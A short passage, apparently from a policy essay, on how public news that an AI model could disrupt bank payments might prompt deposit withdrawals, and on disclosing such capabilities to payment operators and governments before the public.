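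If a central bank announced that a new model could stop a large bank's payments, some depositors might move their money before any attack, much as Duffie and Younger fear they would after news of a real one. Investors have reacted to news about what models can do. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the share prices of several cybersecurity firms fell sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos, although investors seem to have worried that the firms' products would become obsolete, not that banks were unsafe. An authority could reduce the risk of withdrawals by warning payment operators first and telling the public once the operators had acted. Anthropic and OpenAI followed a similar order with the weaknesses they found in cryptography, telling the US government before anyone else.
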